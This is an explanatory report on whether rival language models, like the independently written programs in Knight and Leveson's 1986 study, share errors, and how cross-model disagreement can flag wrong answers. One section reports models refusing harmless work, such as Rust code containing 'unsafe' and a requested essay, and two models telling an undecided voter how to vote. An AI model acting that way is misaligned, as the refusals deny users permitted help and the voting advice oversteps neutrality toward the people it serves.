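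Voting would not have helped some groups of versions. Version 7 failed on 71 cases, and versions 12 and 14 also failed on all of them, so a majority vote among the three could do no better than version 7 alone. Version 7 was written at one university and versions 12 and 14 at the other, so its author had not taken the same classes as theirs.

On the other hand, comparing all 27 versions would have revealed every failure, because six versions were always right. According to the published counts, the versions failed 18,962 times in total, and about 80% of these failures occurred on cases that every other version handled correctly. One version produced about half of the total. Comparison with any other version would therefore have exposed most failures, even though joint failures were about ten times as common as they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

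The students often made the same mistakes because particular parts of the problem were difficult. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is mathematically equivalent, but it gave different results in borderline cases because the programs compared numbers with limited precision. More than one student forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle they form can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Comparing the two versions could have exposed most of the first's failures from this fault but might have exposed none of the second's.

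About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain are most likely to be shared. If so, as a vendor removes the easy errors from its product, a larger proportion of the remaining errors could also appear in its rivals' products.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work. They had limited their original conclusion to one application and had not ruled out N-version programming. But they had warned that the method might be less reliable than theory predicted, and advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until more evidence was available.

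### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

N-version programming remained rare partly because several versions cost several times as much to write as one, but AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. They combined five agent products with 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The paper wrongly reports that 24 of the 1986 versions failed, so the 1986 column below uses the original data.

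| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per version in a million cases | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Expected cases with two or more failures | 127 | 115 |
| Observed cases with two or more failures | 1,255 | 429 |

Joint failures were again more common than if the programs had failed independently, though by a factor of 3.7 instead of 10. Changing the programming language or the agent product did not eliminate this excess. Many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same cases.

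Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is much larger than the smallest one containing them, which is only as wide as the distance between the outer points. A smaller set of failures involved an ambiguity in the specification, which allows two ways of measuring an angle that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the rounding rule supplied with it. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems too broad, since by their own analysis the circle error was a mistake in the programs.

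Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three versions and found that the majority vote failed on 131 cases on average, compared with 387 for a single version. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions.

However, much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which produced more than half of all the failures. The published figures imply that 18 versions, including the bad one, failed on the same 419 cases. Any group of three that contains at least two of these versions gets all 419 wrong. There are 5,406 such groups out of 17,296, and they account for almost all of the average of 131 failures per group. Without the bad program, the mean would have fallen from about 173 failures for a single version to about 123 for a group of three, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

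Those 18 versions also show why investigating disagreements can be better than voting on them. On the 419 cases, a majority vote gives the wrong result in 31% of the groups. But the three versions in a group can all be wrong only if they all belong to the 18, which is true of fewer than 5% of the groups. In the rest, at least one version is right, so investigating a disagreement could reveal the error.

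### Why compilers seemed to share fewer errors

By contrast, in three years of testing with Csmith, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Their explanation is that most compiler bugs occur while the compiler is working on an internal representation of the program, and different compilers use very different representations. The launch programs had no such variety, because every author had to solve the same geometry problems.

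The type of output probably matters too. A Csmith program prints a checksum, a number calculated from many of the program's variables. Two compilers that both mistranslate the program are unlikely to produce the same wrong number unless they made the same mistake. A certificate checker can only accept or reject, so two checkers that are both wrong about a certificate always agree, and every shared error is a false agreement. The experiments also measured different things, since Knight and Leveson counted all shared errors and the compiler observation concerns only false agreement. But Yang and colleagues always found a clear consensus, which suggests that shared errors of any kind were uncommon.

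### Mixing models and voting

The launch program is a single, difficult problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 language models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each pair of remaining faulty programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if the failures were unrelated.

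On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected. This rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The calculation treats all tests in a category as equally difficult, so part of the excess may come from hard tests that many programs fail. But for someone relying on two programs, the effect is the same whether they fail together because they are similar or because the test is hard.

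Taking the majority of three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and a majority of five raised it to 0.91. Reliability here is the share of cases in which the program or group passed every test for a problem. The improvement was less than half of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved about a quarter of that possible gain, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. If chatbots behave similarly, asking both ChatGPT and Gemini a question should help more than rephrasing it for ChatGPT alone.

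No mixture of models did better than the best model on its own. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached a reliability of 0.98, while the best pairing reached 0.97. This is consistent with Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), which reports that experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average" than a single version, because voting can improve on a typical program without improving on the best one. In the coding-agent experiment, no vote could have beaten the 27 versions that never failed. But choosing the best version requires knowing in advance which one it is, and a chatbot user usually does not know.

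Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. Programs that share a misunderstanding therefore do not always agree on a wrong answer. Where these programs failed on different inputs, comparing them would have revealed errors.

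### What carries over to chatbots

In all three experiments that tested for independence, the programs' failures were not independent, but comparing programs still exposed errors, and voting usually did better than an average version. There is little reason to expect chatbots to be more independent than the students' programs, because the students worked separately and still made the same mistakes, and rival chatbots have learned from much of the same text. The size of the effect may be quite different for chatbots, however, and can only be found by measuring it on them.

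The methods are harder to transfer to chatbots than this general lesson. A program has a specification and an exact output, whereas chatbots' answers can differ without conflicting. A partial solution, modeled on Csmith, is to ask only questions with a single correct answer, but this narrows coverage. Csmith could not test strings or decimal arithmetic at the time, and a chatbot comparison limited to dates and figures would miss most bad advice.

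McKeeman's way of shortening a failing test would also need changes for chatbots. A compiler normally gives the same result each time, so one run shows whether a simplification has removed the failure. A chatbot's answers can vary, so a tester would have to run each shortened prompt several times. Shortening a test is still useful for reporting a failure. If a long conversation ends in a false claim about tax, a vendor can investigate it more easily once the user has found a single question that produces the same claim.

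The most useful finding for a vendor may be where the shared errors occurred. In the coding-agent experiment, they were concentrated in two of the 15 conditions, and in the twelve-model study they were more common on edge cases. A vendor that can check only some of the answers on which chatbots agree could start with questions that involve exceptions or limits, such as when an airline owes compensation for a delay.

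## Experiments on disagreement between language models as a sign of error

Two language models' answers can differ completely, slightly or only in wording, whereas two compilers' outputs either match or don't. Researchers therefore often turn disagreement into a score and test how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

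If the score only records whether systems A and B gave different answers, the AUROC for detecting A's errors is the average of the share of A's errors that B disagrees with and the share of A's right answers that B agrees with. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, these shares are 70% and 96%, so the AUROC is 0.83.

### A second model's surprise

Comparing answers normally means that both models have to write one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheaper method in which the second model only reads the first one's answer. Their main measure is cross-model perplexity, which takes five steps:

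1. One model, the generator, answers the question.
2. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the answer together in a single pass, without writing anything.
3. For each token of the answer (a word or part of a word), this pass gives the probability that the verifier would have chosen that token, given the question and the earlier tokens.
4. The negative logarithm of each probability is the verifier's surprise at that token.
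5. The exponential of the average surprise is the perplexity.

If the answer has T tokens and the verifier gives them probabilities q₁ to q_T, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(log q₁ + … + log q_T) / T)

In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The right year is 1941, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gives "1942" a low probability. A one-token answer has a perplexity of 1.25 if its probability is 0.8, and 100 if its probability is 0.01. One unlikely token raises perplexity less in a longer answer. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 give a perplexity of about 10.5.

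The same pass also yields cross-model entropy, which measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability over possible tokens at each position, averaged over the answer. The verifier's probabilities for the first token depend only on the question. So when the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test, cross-model entropy measures the verifier's uncertainty about the question, regardless of the generator's answer.

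Gorbett and Jana formed up to 15 generator–verifier pairs from seven open models with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). They tested the pairs on up to 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, TriviaQA has trivia questions with or without a supporting text, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems.

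On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. A model's own uncertainty can't flag errors that the model makes confidently. For one pair of models, average cross-model perplexity was nine times as high when only the generator was wrong as in all other cases, while the generator's uncertainty hardly changed. The other cases included questions that both models got wrong, so perplexity didn't rise comparably for shared errors.

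The table gives the mean AUROC for pairs in which the verifier was more than five percentage points more accurate than the generator.

| Signal | Extra work | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | None | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | Verifier reads the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | Verifier reads the answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
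| Asking the verifier if the answer is right | Verifier reads the answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether the two models' answers differ | Verifier writes an answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning among ten of the generator's answers) | Generator writes ten answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Checking whether the two answers differed had the highest AUROC on three of the four tests and nearly the highest on the fourth. It takes more compute because the verifier has to write its own answer, which can be long on arithmetic problems. But someone who asks both ChatGPT and Gemini already has two written answers, so that person gains little from the signals that need less compute. For these small models, at least, comparing answers was more useful than asking the verifier directly whether the generator was right, which did little better than guessing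 on most tests.

Reading the answer worked less well on arithmetic. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the difficulty of isolating an error in a long chain of reasoning. Another possible reason is that a verifier assigns a high probability to a wrong total when it has just read the faulty steps behind it, whereas a verifier that solves the problem itself does not start from those steps.

Arithmetic answers also rarely match by accident. When Llama-3-8B checked Mistral-7B, the models' accuracies were about the same on MMLU (62% and 56%) as on GSM8K (61% and 54%), but comparing their answers gave a higher AUROC on GSM8K (0.82) than on MMLU (0.74). This fits the earlier point that comparison exposes more errors when a question has many possible wrong answers.

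Gorbett and Jana also tested whether the verifier should be stronger than the generator or just different from it. On MMLU, a larger lead in accuracy made no clear difference, and the best pair was two similar-sized models from different families (OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B, with an AUROC of 0.90). They conclude that diversity drives the signal there, although both of the smaller Qwen and Llama models scored higher when checked by the larger model from their own family. The smaller Qwen had an AUROC of 0.84 when the larger Qwen checked it and 0.75 when the larger Llama did. The smaller Llama had 0.82 with its larger relative, against 0.79. On TriviaQA, verifiers with a larger lead in accuracy gave better warnings, presumably because they had learned facts that the generator had not.

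### From small models to current products

Experiments on these small models do not establish how useful disagreement is for current products. The generators got between 38% and 76% of the MMLU questions wrong, while leading products now make far fewer mistakes on such tests. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the flagged answers are correct, even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose a signal flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. If half of all answers are wrong, 78% of the flagged answers are wrong, but that share falls to 16% if only 5% of all answers are wrong. But a better second model would also flag fewer right answers, so performance on current products has to be measured directly.

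Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, come somewhat closer to commercial products. They measure disagreement in meaning, using only the models' written answers. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar any two answers are. This gives three quantities:

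- **Own inconsistency** is 1 minus the average similarity among one model's repeated answers.
- **The cross-model gap** is that average similarity minus the average similarity between the model's answers and other models' answers.
- **Total uncertainty** is the sum of the two, which works out to 1 minus the average similarity to the other models' answers.

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.60 to other models' answers. Its own inconsistency is 0.05, so it looks reliable. Adding the 0.35 gap between the two similarities brings total uncertainty to 0.40, which suggests that someone should check the answer.

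The main experiment used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Hamidieh and colleagues calculated each measure from ten answers, all by one model for own inconsistency and two by each of the five models for total uncertainty. Over all the tasks, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.71 for own inconsistency. The largest average gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Keeping only the 80% of HotpotQA answers with the lowest total uncertainty raised accuracy from about 63% to 69%, compared with 66% when answers were chosen by own inconsistency. Among the 5% of answers on which models were most consistent, where asking one model again would have given a user almost no warning of an error, the cross-model gap was still larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

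On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 0.59 and 0.53 for own inconsistency. Comparison with other models helped in both cases, but 0.58 is a weak signal, and both tested models are now old. A separate test compared larger models with the same group of 7–9 billion parameter models. The AUROC tended to fall as the model under test grew, although total uncertainty remained better than own inconsistency. Comparison with weaker rivals may therefore be less useful for detecting a leading product's errors.

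Newer models can also agree on wrong answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed. But a comparison can reveal an error even when neither model knows the answer. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), every model's accuracy was near zero on questions about winning lottery numbers from draws before 2010. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer, while other models gave wrong numbers. A user who saw both responses would have had reason to doubt the numbers.

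### Conflicts between values

A chatbot can fail without making a factual error, for example by refusing a harmless request or helping with one that its vendor's rules forbid. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures by creating requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Doing exactly what the user asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

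The researchers drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write the requests, including versions in which the user clearly favours one of the two values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, which twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered.

To measure disagreement, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus write a scale for each of the two values in a scenario. Each scale ran from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), with a description of each step. An automated process then matched every answer to a step on each scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' positions on whichever scale gives the larger figure. If three models are at 1 and two are at 5 on that scale, the score is 1.96. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Because a standard deviation is at most half the range,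 a score of 1.5 guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart.

They then checked whether five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each answer, and an answer failed if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table compares 1,000 random scenarios with 1,000 on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed.

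| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

All five models were 4.6 times as likely to fail when they disagreed. The random sample contained only about 11 such cases, so the true ratio could plausibly be between about 2.4 and 9.

The middle row shows that disagreement mostly coincided with failures by some of the models. This is expected because a wider range of answers is more likely to include a bad one. The last row is more surprising, because a wider range should also be more likely to include a good one. Zhang and colleagues argue that when very different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves may be at fault. In some scenarios, the Model Spec's instruction to assume good intentions conflicted with its safety restrictions,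 so both helping and refusing broke a rule. Some of the difference may arise simply because difficult requests produce both more disagreement and more failures.

Other disagreements pointed to faults in particular models. Grok 4 told an undecided voter to vote for Kamala Harris, and GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, apparently because of the word, although these types are a normal feature of the language. Smaller models handled the request correctly, so the majority response among large models would have been a poor guide to the correct one.

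Comparing models also missed some failures. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so their disagreement score was low. The judges found that the refusals broke the Model Spec's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion.

The judges' verdicts are uncertain. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which is only moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. o3, which was also one of the five models under test, accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it for omitting established science. The percentages in the table therefore depend partly on how these judges interpret ambiguous rules,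 and a vendor would need people to review the cases before changing either the rules or a model.

### A silently wrong code translation

In code translation, running the program can often settle a disagreement between models. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing language models on business tasks, including translating database programs from Oracle's language into that of PostgreSQL, a rival database. The researchers ran the original programs on a real Oracle database and used the output as the reference for checking the translations.

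The translation system's own checks missed many errors. In one full run, the system accepted 114 of 216 translated pieces of code, but 25 of those were wrong or impossible to verify. Some of the wrong ones ran without an error message. For example, one reported that two collections of data were unequal when Oracle reported them equal.

The team found the first of these silent errors by accident. They were trying a second model to save money, and it disagreed with the original model on one piece of code. They read both translations and saw that the original model's was wrong, although the system had accepted it. Nobody had suspected that code beforehand, whereas Brooks and the blogger consulted a second chatbot because they already had doubts.

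This is one case, and Grynets and colleagues do not report how many disagreements they examined or how many revealed no error. It shows that comparison can reveal an unsuspected error, but not how often. The testing system now stores every model's result on each piece of code, so engineers can look up disagreements without running new tests. When results conflict, they give most weight to running the code, followed by human judgement and then automatic checks of the text. They may use a language model's verdict to help explain the conflict, but not to decide which result is right.

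### Where false alarms come from

Wording is the simplest cause of false alarms. Cross-model perplexity can be high for a correct answer because the verifier would have phrased it differently. Gorbett and Jana found cross-model entropy less sensitive to this, and Hamidieh and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing meanings. But comparing overall meaning may miss small differences that matter. For example, two paragraphs of savings advice could be rated almost identical even if one gives the Isa allowance as £20,000 and the other as £25,000.

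Disagreement is harder to interpret when a question has several good answers. Two summaries of a news article can emphasise different points without either being wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the cross-model gap worked best on tasks where models tended to get the same questions right, and poorly on summaries. They recommend it mainly for questions with a single correct answer.

Disagreement can also come from the other model's mistake. On the summarising task, Qwen2.5-7B produced acceptable summaries 48% of the time, while none of the other four models exceeded 20%. The cross-model gap had an AUROC of 0.31 for Qwen, so it was usually larger for Qwen's good summaries than for its bad ones. Hamidieh and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing models of similar size. Gorbett and Jana used only verifiers that were at least as accurate as the generator. The vendor of the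 best product on the market has no rival product that accurate to compare against, so it should expect many disagreements in which its own answer is right.

Some of the conflicts in the value study came from acceptable differences in policy. One user asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges found every answer compliant, as they did in 17.9% of the high-disagreement scenarios. A vendor looking for outright violations would count such a disagreement as a false alarm, but Zhang and colleagues find it useful because it suggests that the rules do not distinguish a good answer from a merely acceptable one.

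Finally, the testing system may be at fault. During one network outage, Grynets and colleagues' system recorded 109 translations as failures although the model had no chance to produce them. The system now marks such results as inconclusive. In the same project, a model acting as a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it was given them again, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The researchers therefore check for faults in the test before attributing an error to a model, and they compare results only when the models ran under the same conditions.

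## Measurements of the errors that rival models share

The example of systems A and B assumed an error correlation of 0.3. Researchers have measured this correlation by giving rival language models the same questions and grading the answers. The averages range from about 0.25 to 0.53, depending on the models and questions, so the example was realistic or slightly optimistic. Researchers have also counted how often the models' wrong answers match and how often all the models fail on the same question.

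### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results from two public leaderboards. One, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. The other, run by the AI company Hugging Face, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

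When two models on Helm both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models on that leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A test writer may include an option that results from a common slip, and two people who had never met might both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth.

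Two models' wrong answers matched more often when the models shared a vendor or were both more accurate. On Helm, a common vendor added about 2 percentage points to the match rate. Accuracy had a larger effect. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 74% of the time instead of 60%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a common vendor added 7 points and the same increase in accuracy added 5.

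The effect of accuracy matters more to users than the effect of a common vendor. Users can avoid comparing two OpenAI models, but they tend to choose the best products, and accurate models give matching wrong answers most often. The table uses the paper's regressions to estimate the effect of accuracy for two Helm models from different companies.

| Out of 1,000 Helm questions (estimates) | Two average models | Two more accurate models |
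|---|---|---|
| Errors per model | 286 | 146 |
| Both wrong | 163 | 89 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 98 | 65 |
| Share of one model's errors that the other exposes | 66% | 55% |

Comparison misses fewer errors in the more accurate pair, 65 instead of 98, because that pair makes fewer errors. But it also reveals a smaller share of the errors that pair makes. A vendor whose product improves along with its rivals' should therefore expect comparison to reveal a falling share of its remaining errors.

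*HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often models make things up, seems to show the opposite. The questions on which two DeepSeek models gave invented answers overlapped by 65.8%, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. The two findings are compatible because a model that makes few errors can share only a few with other models, whereas Kim and colleagues considered only the questions that both models got wrong and checked whether their answers matched.

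Shared errors also make a third model a poor judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

### A panel of nine models

Kohli's estimate of about two effective votes came from a test of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

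All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If they had erred independently, this would have happened on fewer than one item. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Nine independent judges of this quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they were unanimous.

On 29 of the 51 items that all nine models missed, the models all gave the same wrong answer. On the other 22, their wrong answers differed, so a user who saw all nine answers would have had a warning.

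Most users compare two products, however, and the choice of pair made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most highly correlated errors, at 0.60, although different companies make them. Each was wrong on about 32% of items. By the formula for joint errors, both were wrong on about 23%, so Gemini was right on only about 26% of the items that Claude got wrong. For an average pair on the panel, the figure is about 41%. Comparing answers would expose a somewhat larger share of errors than these percentages, since two wrong answers could differ.

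These items are unusual because people also disagree about them. Kohli took them from a collection in which 100 people had labelled each item, and drew equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement. The "right" answer was whichever label most people chose. Only 179 of the 1,000 items had a label that at least 80% of people chose, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on those 179 clearer items. They were worth 1.99 on a separate test with settled answers, where the panel was 92.7% accurate.

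People appeared more independent than the models. Ten human labels were worth 5.8 independent votes on the main set of items, and 4.8 and 4.0 on two others where the models scored 2.35 and 2.48. But this comparison favours people. The most common human label counts as correct, so only the models can be wrong as a group. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item instead of following the same ten people through the test, and this would hide any habits that particular people shared.

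### Questions that every model gets wrong

In June 2026, Chen measured the all-wrong rate on up to 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. The counts in the table are small, so the true rates could be quite different from the measured ones.

| Questions | Models | All wrong | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
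| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |

On the first set of mathematics problems, Chen compared the result with a standard statistical model in which a single hidden difficulty affects every language model's chance of solving a problem. The statistical model matches how often pairs of language models fail together. It predicts that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1% of the 330 problems, or about 7, but they all failed on 17. That is about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 3.4. Giving each pair its own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%.

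One explanation is that all the models fail the same few problems for the same reason, which pairwise figures cannot show. The answer key could also be wrong for some of the 17 problems. For the programming contests, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems where a known correct solution passed the grader.

The factor of 2.5 matters to someone who combines many models. In random groups from the pool, it was smaller in smaller groups and disappeared in groups of two. Someone comparing only ChatGPT and Gemini can therefore rely on the ordinary correlation between them. The two will still both fail on more than 5.2% of such problems, because they both miss every problem that all 67 models miss, as well as some others.

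### Multiple-choice tests and open questions

The two science rows in the table use questions from the same test. For the free-response version, Chen removed the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. Average accuracy among the 11 models that took both versions fell from 66% to 51%. The free-response version also had questions that every model missed, while the multiple-choice version had none.

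Guessing explains part of the difference. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, there would be only a 0.6% chance that all of them would be wrong. A large enough group will nearly always include a lucky guess, which counts as a success even if no model knew the answer. Models can seldom guess correctly when they have no options to choose from.

Five AI judges graded the free-response answers, and the number of questions that every model failed depends heavily on how many judges had to accept an answer as correct. Of the 130 questions, 79 received a usable answer from every model. Every model failed 10 of those 79 when a majority of judges had to accept an answer, 19 (24.1%) when all five had to, and 3 (3.8%) when one was enough. Models did worse on the excluded questions, so the rate for the full set would probably have been higher.

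People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the free-response figure reflects their use better than the zero from multiple choice. It is still a poor estimate of how often users encounter shared errors. The questions were graduate-level and chosen for their difficulty, and everyday questions about opening hours or tax allowances are presumably easier. But a user who asks two chatbots has fewer chances of getting a right answer than one who asks 18.

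Open-ended questions also make it less likely that two wrong answers will match. Chen counts a question as all wrong even if the models gave 18 different answers, a conflict that any user who compared them would see. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that one model, asked the same question three times, gave three different wrong dates. Three popular models also all failed to give the correct title of a researcher's dissertation, and two models that invent a title are unlikely to invent the same one.

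But open answers can also be wrong in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and the correlation between different models' errors was 0.59. At that correlation, 30 estimates from different models give about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. If two chatbots both put a cost at several times its true value, a user may take their similar answers as confirmation.

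So open questions probably produce more shared errors than multiple-choice tests suggest, but a smaller proportion of those errors are false agreements. None of these experiments measures the net effect, which users would most like to know.

### Consistent answers and partners from other families

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding tested whether the answers a model gives consistently are correct. He used results from 53 people on a graduate computing course, who had each put their assigned questions to OpenAI models 50 times. The science questions came from the same test that Chen used. On 77% of the question results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. Of those consistent answers, 48% were wrong, and asking again would rarely have alerted a user to the error.

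A model from another vendor gave a warning in some of these cases. As mentioned earlier, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15 questions they both missed. That result came from a small follow-up on 46 science questions, where the figures were 10 of 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7. Chance would have produced matches between 27% and 38% of the time, allowing for each model's preferred answer letters, so the Opus result could easily be luck. A minority of the questions also seem to have been ambiguous or wrongly marked, which would make the models look worse than they were.

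Asking a second vendor's model is still better than asking one model repeatedly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Kohli's nine different models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, although on a different task.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families and found that pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but both models accepted the same false claim about as often. Their main comparison used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it treats a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, while the share of false claims that both models accepted was 8.9%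 and 9.8%, respectively. With a second type of probe, pairs from different families again had a lower correlation (0.35, compared with 0.42), but they accepted a slightly larger share of the same false claims (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

Two readers that each make many errors will share some by coincidence. In this experiment, coincidence accounted for about half of all false agreement, and choosing a model from another family does not reduce it. Accuracy therefore matters at least as much as independence. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a vendor would learn more by testing a particular partner than by checking who made it.

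These family figures come from probes, not written answers, so they may not hold for what users see. Gorbett and colleagues report a higher rate of false agreement for written answers (13.3%) than for the first type of probe (9.1%), after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. The errors were about equally correlated in both. Kohli's results on written verdicts also suggest that family makes little difference. Correlations were only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families, and keeping just the best model from each family left seven models together worth 1.93 votes.

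### Why rival models make the same mistakes

Models can make the same errors because some questions are difficult, so correlated errors don't prove that two models have a common origin. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without sharing any code. Researchers try to separate the effect of difficulty from other causes, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the result depends on how they model difficulty and which models they include. If all the models in a study are similar, a question they miss for some other shared reason looks the same as a hard question. Whether a shared error comes from difficulty or another cause matters mainly to a vendor deciding what to do about it.

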